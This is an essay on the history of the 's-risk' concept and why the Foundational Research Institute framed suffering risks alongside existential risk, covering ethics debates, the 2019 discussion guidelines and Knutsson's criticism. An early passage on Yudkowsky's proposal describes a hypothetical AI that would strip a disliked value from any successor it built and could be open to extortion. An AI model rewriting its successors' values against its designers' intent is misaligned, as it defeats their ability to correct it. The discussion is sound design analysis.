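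Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the same danger as a design problem in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last edited on 5 December 2017. He proposes keeping the design of a good AI far from that of a terrible one, meaning one that would lead to an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Sotala and Gloor discussed this proposal. Yudkowsky doesn't mention s-risks or FRI, so he was not necessarily replying to either.

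Giving an AI an exact description of human values is dangerous because a minus sign could be misplaced, and also because the AI would learn from the description which outcome is the worst possible, and so which threat would work best against it.

Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a decoy. The programmers could tell it that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to produce these pieces of paper.

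But he thinks the decoy would fail. The AI would realize that the only reason anyone would produce the string is that the AI dislikes it, so it would delete the dislike from any successor it built. A better decoy would be an otherwise unimportant event that was going to happen at least once anyway. The programmers would have to set how much the AI cared about the event so that it made only a small effort to prevent it and didn't neglect everything else.

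He therefore prefers to leave the description out. An early AI would perform limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it had to learn from examples, the people labelling them could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad".

Yudkowsky's view gives some support to both Lumifer and cousin_it. He agrees with Lumifer that hells are a small target, and says that an AI with almost any simple goal would merely kill us. He sees this as a reason to keep well away from hells. Designers can't keep well away from extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it.

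A reader pointed out a drawback of the solution in a comment on the copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published his AI safety articles. If such an AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would have no preference. It also wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader asked how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they want to avoid, since valuing a pain-free life means preferring it to a painful one. Using one label for everything as bad as death or worse partly answers this, because the AI could learn that pain is bad without learning to rank the worst outcomes. But Yudkowsky concedes that an AI might still work out the full description indirectly.

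### Would human survival reduce suffering elsewhere?

Christiano also asked whether civilizations that hate suffering prevent more of it than they cause. They might use their power to stop it, but they are also the natural targets for extortion. If they cause more than they prevent, someone concerned only with suffering has less reason to want humanity to survive.

In his first comment, Christiano guessed that mature civilizations of this kind reduce s-risks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He later argued that almost all s-risks happen because of civilizations that hate suffering. Wei Dai thought it just as plausible that they reduce the total, and wanted humanity to survive until it understood ethics and decision theory well enough to answer the question. Dai thought that if survival turned out to be a mistake, a well-designed AI could act on that later. Gloor worried that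 such an AI might get some of the theory wrong and reach the wrong answer.

tristanm suggested that the practical question might not matter much, because successful work on friendly AI would be the best protection against both extinction and s-risks. The later guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk disagrees. It says that aligning AI with human intentions appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

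Christiano proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on the easiest ways of reducing s-risks, and effective altruists focused on suffering would do fewer things that tended to lead to the world's destruction. He reasoned that if only people with suffering-focused values worked on s-risks, they would have a strong incentive to spread those values, which would be bad for people who weigh happiness and suffering more evenly. Sotala supported the compromise and, with a smiley, agreed "not to destroy the world".

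### The pinprick objection

Baumann's FAQ of September 2017 drew a different challenge when he posted it on the EA Forum. A reader asked why anyone should minimize total suffering, which grows with the population, rather than average suffering per person. Another commenter answered that averages give the wrong result in a world where everybody is being tortured. Adding people who are tortured slightly less would lower the average but make that world worse.

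The same commenter then argued that counting only total suffering also leads to absurd results, with an example he or she thought came from Shulman. It compares three worlds:

- In world A, seven billion people suffer horrendous torture.
- In world B, TREE(4) people live in lifelong bliss, except that each of them feels a single pinprick. TREE(4) is a number from mathematics that is too large to write out.
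- In world C, nobody exists.

Suppose being tortured is as bad as a trillion trillion pinpricks. World A then contains 7 × 10^33 pinpricks' worth of suffering, which is negligible compared with TREE(4). Someone who minimizes total suffering must prefer C to A and A to B, and so would choose the torture of seven billion people over a vast paradise with pinpricks. Classical utilitarians rank the worlds B, C, A from best to worst, as most people probably would.

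The objection is that tiny pains shouldn't add up to something worse than torture, and that the bliss in world B should count for something. This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects both claims, but many people with suffering-focused values accept at least one. They give some weight to happiness or think that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. The commenter also admitted that adding up happiness has a similar problem, since it could justify torturing seven billion people for the sake of enough other people whose lives are barely worth living.

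The objection affects the 2016 definition of an s-risk, which world B could meet for the same reason as the utopia with headaches, but not the 2017 definitions. Pinpricks also give no one a reason to care less about a future with billions of billions of people in agony. A classical utilitarian would want to prevent that future too, unless it brought greater happiness. The objection is therefore to one strict moral view that makes s-risks a priority, and people can reject that view and still want to prevent s-risks.

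## Why did the institute present suffering risks alongside existential risk?

FRI most likely presented the two together because its writers were addressing people who already thought about the long-term future in terms of existential risk, and they wanted to cooperate with them. They said so, though not as an explanation of the label. They may also have wanted to make a strange idea respectable and to separate it from the conclusion that human extinction would be good, but the evidence for those two motives is mostly indirect.

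The framing changed over the years. In the edited version of the 2016 essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, Althaus and Gloor tell readers to "differentiate between" existential risks and suffering risks. Nine months after the essay came out, Daniel described s-risks as a subclass of existential risk. In December 2019, FRI's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, again put the two side by side when it wrote about the "x-risk-oriented" and "s-risk-oriented" parts of one community.

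No one at FRI is known to have explained these changes. The 2016 essay and the 2017 talk had different authors, so the difference between them may not reflect a change of mind. A speaker introducing an unfamiliar idea also has good reason to start from a familiar one.

### Starting from what people knew

Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covered at least some futures full of suffering, as Althaus and Gloor said in the essay and Daniel said in Boston. Althaus and Gloor thought the definition lumped together things that people should keep apart, while Daniel used it to place s-risks in a category his listeners knew. The definition allowed both framings, so it doesn't explain why anyone preferred one over the other.

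The intended audience explains more of this choice. Althaus and Gloor begin by observing that people and organizations concerned with the long-term future had so far focused their discussion on existential risk. They wanted to change that discussion, so they had to use its terms. Daniel ends his notes by addressing a "far-future shaping community". In his comparison with a long drive, its members all sit in the same car, whether they worry about extinction or s-risks.

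The foundation explained its motive most clearly in its plans for 2020. It said that the best work on reducing s-risks draws on many academic disciplines, and that the people who care about the long-term future have diverse backgrounds and partly share its priorities. It therefore concentrated on making s-risks a well-established priority among them. This explanation came three years after the essay and describes the strategy of 2019, but the strategy was probably not new, since it fits what Daniel said in 2017.

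### Work that serves both aims

Some AI safety work reduces both extinction risk and s-risks. Althaus and Gloor mention this in a footnote, and Daniel made it part of his main case, telling his audience that they were "already doing work that reduces s-risk". The abstract of his talk presents s-risk work as a complement to work on extinction, and s-risks as a reason to focus on AI among the known sources of existential risk.

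Shared work is a reason to tie s-risks to AI safety rather than to existential risk in general. Asteroids and engineered viruses are also existential risks, but preventing them does little to improve the futures in which people survive. If shared work had been the institute's only motive, "AI risk" would have been a better category than "existential risk".

In the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk, one participant pointed out that safe AI has an advantage as a common goal, because everyone could work on building an AI that helps people reflect on philosophy, whatever they expected to conclude. People who suspect that suffering outweighs everything else could want that AI, and so could people who suspect the opposite.

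Gloor later thought the overlap was less simple. After leaving the institute, he wrote that AI alignment research probably makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely, and that it is hard to tell which effect is larger. He suggested judging alignment research and other projects together as a package. If alignment research changed expected suffering by anywhere from one unit less to one unit more, and measures aimed directly at s-risks removed three units, doing both would remove between two and four. People could then support the package without first agreeing on the effect of alignment research alone.

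### Compromise with people who want humanity to survive

In the edited essay, Althaus and Gloor argue that everyone working on s-risks should aim to compromise with people who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They write that readers should complement other people's efforts to ensure survival, rather than fight them, by taking care of what could go wrong. They also name a common opponent, the "future apathists" who don't care about the long-term future at all, and warn of a general drift towards disaster when everyone follows their own incentives.

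Both groups can gain by compromising. Suppose each has a favourite project that is worth 10 to itself but does 6 worth of harm to the other group. If both go ahead, each ends up with 4. If both agree to switch to projects worth 7 to themselves that do the other group no harm, each gets 7. But a group that keeps its favourite project while the other switches gets 10 and leaves the other with 1. Each group is therefore tempted to break the agreement, which will hold only if they trust each other or have some other reason to keep it.

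Reputation therefore matters, because an organization that seemed to regard human survival as a mistake would struggle to find partners among people trying to ensure it. Presenting s-risks as part of the same broad project would help, although the essay doesn't give this as a reason for the terminology.

These passages, like any sentence about cooperation on the essay's page, could be newer than 2016. Somebody has edited the page since then, and in 2019 the same two people, Althaus and Gloor, were helping to write a document on how to discuss s-risks cooperatively, *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). Its first draft is dated March 2019 and its last update 10 September.

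The idea of cooperation is older, though. Vollmer and colleagues list earlier writing on the subject, including Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) and *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), both on FRI's website. In June 2017 Gloor also said that he and Althaus had deliberately written a balanced essay. It is therefore fairly safe to count cooperation among the motives in 2016, but not to rely on the exact words.

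Gloor later argued that people who want a vast future should take reasonable precautions against causing an s-risk by accident, just as parents who want many children should take reasonable care that none of them ends up predictably miserable. This gives people who work on extinction some responsibility for s-risks, even if they put no special weight on suffering. The argument came too late to show why the institute chose the original framing, but it is perhaps the best reason to think the framing was a good idea.

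### Votes in a moral parliament

The essay also appeals to moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral view is right. Althaus and Gloor recommend a "parliamentary model" for dealing with it. A person imagines a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

Someone might give a 70% chance to a view that values a huge, happy future and a 30% chance to a suffering-focused one. If they act only on the more likely view, all the money goes towards survival. In the parliament, the 30 delegates for suffering-focused ethics can trade their votes on other questions for some of the budget. Althaus and Gloor conclude that reducing suffering should get "many votes" and that s-risks should get significant resources.

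The number of delegates each view gets depends on how likely the person thinks it is to be right. Someone who gives suffering-focused ethics a 1% chance assigns it one delegate in a hundred, who has little to bargain with. The argument also works in the other direction, since a person who is 70% confident in suffering-focused ethics has 30 delegates who want humanity to flourish. Althaus and Gloor accept this, and say that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to preserve humanity's "option value", because later generations can work out which view is right only if humanity survives.

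Moral uncertainty therefore gives both groups a reason to support a mixture of the two kinds of work. That supports presenting them together, but it doesn't require calling s-risks existential risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017) claim in their abstract that preventing s-risks is "the common interest of many different value systems", but that doesn't require it either, because a common interest can have its own name.

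### Did s-risks borrow respectability?

Daniel hoped that s-risks could win support despite sounding weird, as AI safety had, if solid arguments supported them. He doesn't say that placing s-risks inside existential risk would help, so it is an inference that he or his colleagues chose the framing for its respectability.

It is reasonable to suspect that the institute presented suffering risks alongside existential risk partly for strategic reasons. When it later looked for a new name, it avoided the word "suffering" partly because of what outsiders associated with it, so the staff did consider how their terms sounded. Vollmer and colleagues also wrote frankly that they expected good relations with other effective altruists to bring regular retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers.

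But most people in 2016 found existential risk a strange subject too. Linking s-risks to it could give them credibility among effective altruists but hardly anywhere else. The staff also didn't always use the new term when they wanted to reach existential risk researchers. In 2019 the foundation held three workshops. Two of them, one for junior researchers and one for a mixed group, were titled "S-risk research workshop". The third, titled "Preventing disvalue from AI", brought together 21 researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

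Whatever its purpose, the framing didn't bring the groups together quickly. In its December 2019 review, the foundation said the groups had collaborated little until 2018, despite similar philosophical views and a shared concern about AI, and that its work on s-risks had received less attention as a result. It said it had worked hard over the past four years to "bridge this divide" by asking others for feedback, visiting other research groups, and moving from public moral advocacy towards research. That period began around the end of 2015, so it includes both the essay and the talk, but the foundation doesn't list the term "s-risk" among these efforts.

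### Gloor's account of how the research began

Gloor's recollection helps separate the reasons for studying s-risks from the reasons for presenting them as the institute did. He wrote that he and others took up the subject because of their values, not because s-risks seemed particularly likely or easy to prevent. Those values made a class of outcomes seem overwhelmingly bad, so they set out to study whether such outcomes could happen and how to avoid them.

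He thought that most research aimed at doing good starts with a known problem and looks for a solution. Starting instead with the worst imaginable outcome has two disadvantages. People who look for reasons to expect something terrible are likely to find them and give them too much weight. They also don't consider at first whether anyone can do anything about the problem, and preventing an s-risk may depend on predicting a world that advanced AI has already transformed.

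Daniel had begun with Bostrom's definition and placed s-risks within it, as if they had come from the study of existential risk. Gloor's account suggests that starting from existential risk was a way of explaining the idea to others. The researchers themselves had reached it through suffering-focused ethics.

This is one person's memory from several years later, and Gloor was explaining why the research was difficult, not why the institute chose its terms, but it fits the earlier history. Tomasik was writing about future suffering before FRI existed, and he had worked out what he was worried about before he described his goal in Bostrom's language in 2012.

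### Keeping away from the idea that extinction would be good

Anyone who cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may come to think that the future will be bad overall, and could easily conclude that it would be better if humanity died out. Tomasik recognized in 2012 that reducing extinction risk might be bad by his values, and the essay's comparison with a lottery leads a reader who gives suffering enough weight relative to happiness to the same conclusion. FRI therefore had a reason to make clear that it wasn't recommending extinction.

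The term "s-risk" was useful for this because it refers to particular events that people can try to prevent, so someone can oppose s-risks without taking a view on whether the future as a whole is worth having. Calling them existential risks goes further, because it puts them in the same category as extinction. The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2018 have a similar effect. They describe its vision as a world without extreme suffering that "offers a fulfilling life for all sentient beings". An empty universe would meet only the first part of that vision, since nobody would be there to live a fulfilling life.

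There is no statement from 2016 or 2017 that the institute chose this framing to keep people from asking when extinction would be preferable, and Daniel's title is some evidence against that motive. Calling s-risks the *worst* existential risks implies that some outcomes are worse than extinction, which could lead a listener to ask that question. A speaker who mainly wanted to avoid it would probably have chosen a different title.

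The institute's fullest statement on extinction is in the 2019 guidelines. Vollmer and colleagues write that their community had "always taken great pains" to discourage anyone from trying to increase extinction risk or from using violence. They thought people were most likely to do harm if they held three beliefs together:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do what seems best by one's own calculation, even against common sense and the views of nearly everyone else.
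- One should take ideas literally and act on them in creative and unconventional ways.

The institute already discouraged the second belief. The third was a core idea of effective altruism, and the institute didn't want to discourage it in general. So it asked writers to promote the first belief less and to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks instead. It also asked them to imagine their least sophisticated reader and check that this person wouldn't conclude that extinction was a good idea.

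The institute opposed violence for both moral and practical reasons. It held that violence violates people's rights and that nearly all effective altruists strongly oppose it. It also thought that any attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Such an attempt would destroy the reputation of everyone who works to reduce suffering, and shut them out of the AI research where they hoped to do the most good. The institute called violence of this kind "simply unacceptable" and said that people who advocated it were not welcome, though it knew of no specific cases.

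This is a clear position on what people should do, but it doesn't imply that extinction would be bad. Someone could think an empty universe better than the likely future and still accept every rule in the document. In 2018, one of the foundation's fund managers had said they personally held such a view, but that it would not affect the fund's decisions. When a reader asked in the comments on the plans for 2020 whether people could still argue for other priorities over extinction risk, the answer was that this seemed fine. Advocating *voluntary* human extinction was more doubtful, according to the same answer, because it might inspire others to write riskier things, and much would depend on how the author put it.

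### A matching document for existential risk

Nick Beckstead's counterpart to the guidelines, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), gave advice to organizations that wrote mainly about survival. Beckstead was then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, the largest funder in effective altruism. He asked writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with great suffering, and to avoid giving the impression that concern for the long-term future is only about extinction.

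Althaus and Gloor had made almost exactly this complaint in 2016, but now Beckstead was making it. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Shulman, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project all endorsed his document. Beckstead also suggested that writers discuss ways to reduce "astronomical harms" where the audience might be receptive, and put this suggestion in bold because it mattered especially to the Effective Altruism Foundation.

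Each side therefore gave something up. Writers on existential risk would mention bad futures more often, and writers on s-risks would insist less that the future might be bad overall. This exchange is much better evidence of a deliberate effort to link the two subjects than anything from 2016 or 2017. The parallel with existential risk had also lasted. Vollmer and colleagues explained that their new definition would limit s-risks to the most important scenarios, just as Bostrom's definition covers only a "drastic" loss of potential.

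In June 2019, between the first draft of the guidelines and their last update, the institute revised the passage in Daniel's notes acknowledging that many people care more about a flourishing future. The revised passage matches what the guidelines recommend. No one has said that the guidelines prompted the revision, but the revision is another reason not to assume that the original pages were as cooperative in tone as the current ones.

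### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, thought this cooperation had gone badly wrong. In an October 2019 essay, last updated in 2022, he objected that both documents were private, that they were meant to influence which moral views people discussed in public, and that money was involved. In July 2019, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded the foundation $1 million, and Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, sent Knutsson the two documents. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant.

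Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. He had gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that it might not have been made without them. The Open Philanthropy Project replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. In a separate account of his messages to Torges, Knutsson reports that Torges first said he couldn't share more information and then that the foundation wasn't interested in discussing the matter with him. These replies don't establish whether the grant was conditional on the guidelines.

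In the message that came with the documents, Torges wrote that the foundation would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but that better-known texts would take its perspective into account more. He mentioned the chance to comment on articles by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. At least one director therefore saw the arrangement as an exchange, and thought that promoting s-risks less was part of what the foundation gave up.

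Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation, though he didn't accuse anyone at FRI of malice and thought Torges sincerely wanted to help those who suffer. He argued that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it seems to imply that one should kill everyone and replace them if the replacements would be happy enough. If dangerous conclusions are a reason to be quiet about a moral view, that should apply to optimists as well as pessimists.

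Beckstead's document partly meets this objection. It contains the same rule against violence and a warning against "naive forms of consequentialism", which would include the reasoning Knutsson describes, but no request to say less often that the future will be good. The rule against violence is easy to defend, but asking university researchers to say less about whether the future will be bad is harder to defend, because they might have good grounds to believe it will be. Vollmer and colleagues did tell writers not to lie and to put honesty before cooperation when the two conflicted. Knutsson asked the institute to remove him from its website that July.

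In its plans for 2020, the foundation admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner, and it then made them public. One reader still thought the arrangement was uneven, because people who value happiness and suffering equally already have a reason to worry about s-risks and give up little by mentioning them, whereas people with suffering-focused views had to weaken their own case. The foundation replied that both documents asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, that balanced arguments were more persuasive, and that most people it had consulted approved. It promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020.

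Other effective altruists were mostly unsympathetic to Knutsson. In *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, a forum thread about his essay, one commenter thought it very reasonable to have guidelines that don't encourage people to end the world, and called the essay a "petty drama". Another would have welcomed a shorter, better researched essay on the same themes. Most of the thread was about Knutsson's other accusations, so it is weak evidence of what people thought of the guidelines.

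### Does the label hide a disagreement?

The reader who thought the bargain uneven had noticed a more general problem, which is that people can accept the claim "S-risks are existential risks" while disagreeing about whether humanity's survival is good. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 and someone with an exchange rate of a million can both agree to work on preventing the worst futures, and find out only later that one of them also wants to prevent extinction and the other doesn't. The same reader suggested two organizations, one to work on s-risks and stress moral uncertainty, and another to argue for suffering-focused ethics.

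The foundation was open with its donors about this. It recommended donating to people who gave significant credence to suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks fairly likely compared with very good futures, or considered the work neglected and tractable. Any one of these was enough, so donors could support the work for quite different reasons. That may be the best defence of using one label despite a disagreement, as long as someone explains the disagreement to those who ask.

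The phrase "worst existential risks" in Daniel's title was also open to misreading. He promised in his notes to qualify it, and he explicitly rejected the argument that the worst risks must be the best ones to work on. Even so, one LessWrong reader in 2017 thought he was arguing by definition, first defining s-risks as the worst things possible and then concluding that people should work on them. The reader admitted that this was probably unfair. Daniel had tried to prevent this misunderstanding, and another title might have made that easier.

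Knutsson and MichaelA both object to the claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks, since they hold that the two overlap only in part. The commenter on Baumann's FAQ, who remembered the Extropians discussing bad futures in the late 1990s, had the opposite complaint and thought that preventing such futures had always been part of work on existential risk. On that view, the 2016 essay was restoring an idea that had been lost as people came to equate existential risk with extinction.

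The commenter also wondered whether two separate definitions might leave out some outcomes that everybody wants to avoid. One such outcome would be a cruel dictatorship that ruled the Earth for a thousand years and then collapsed. It wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover, and it probably wouldn't cause enough suffering to be an s-risk.

### The aim in 2026

The institute's current description of its work mentions neither suffering risks nor existential risk by name. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* states the goal as "to address worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". Most of the work falls under two agendas, one on the character traits of language models and the other on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way AIs bargain that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they had started with.

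The broader phrase "worst-case risks" is now back at the top of the page, where someone worried about extinction could easily take it to include their own concern. Suffering appears one level down, in the agenda on language models, where the group's overall mission is still to reduce "the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI, or s-risks". The foundation had equated "worst-case risks" with s-risks once before, in 2018, until a commenter objected.
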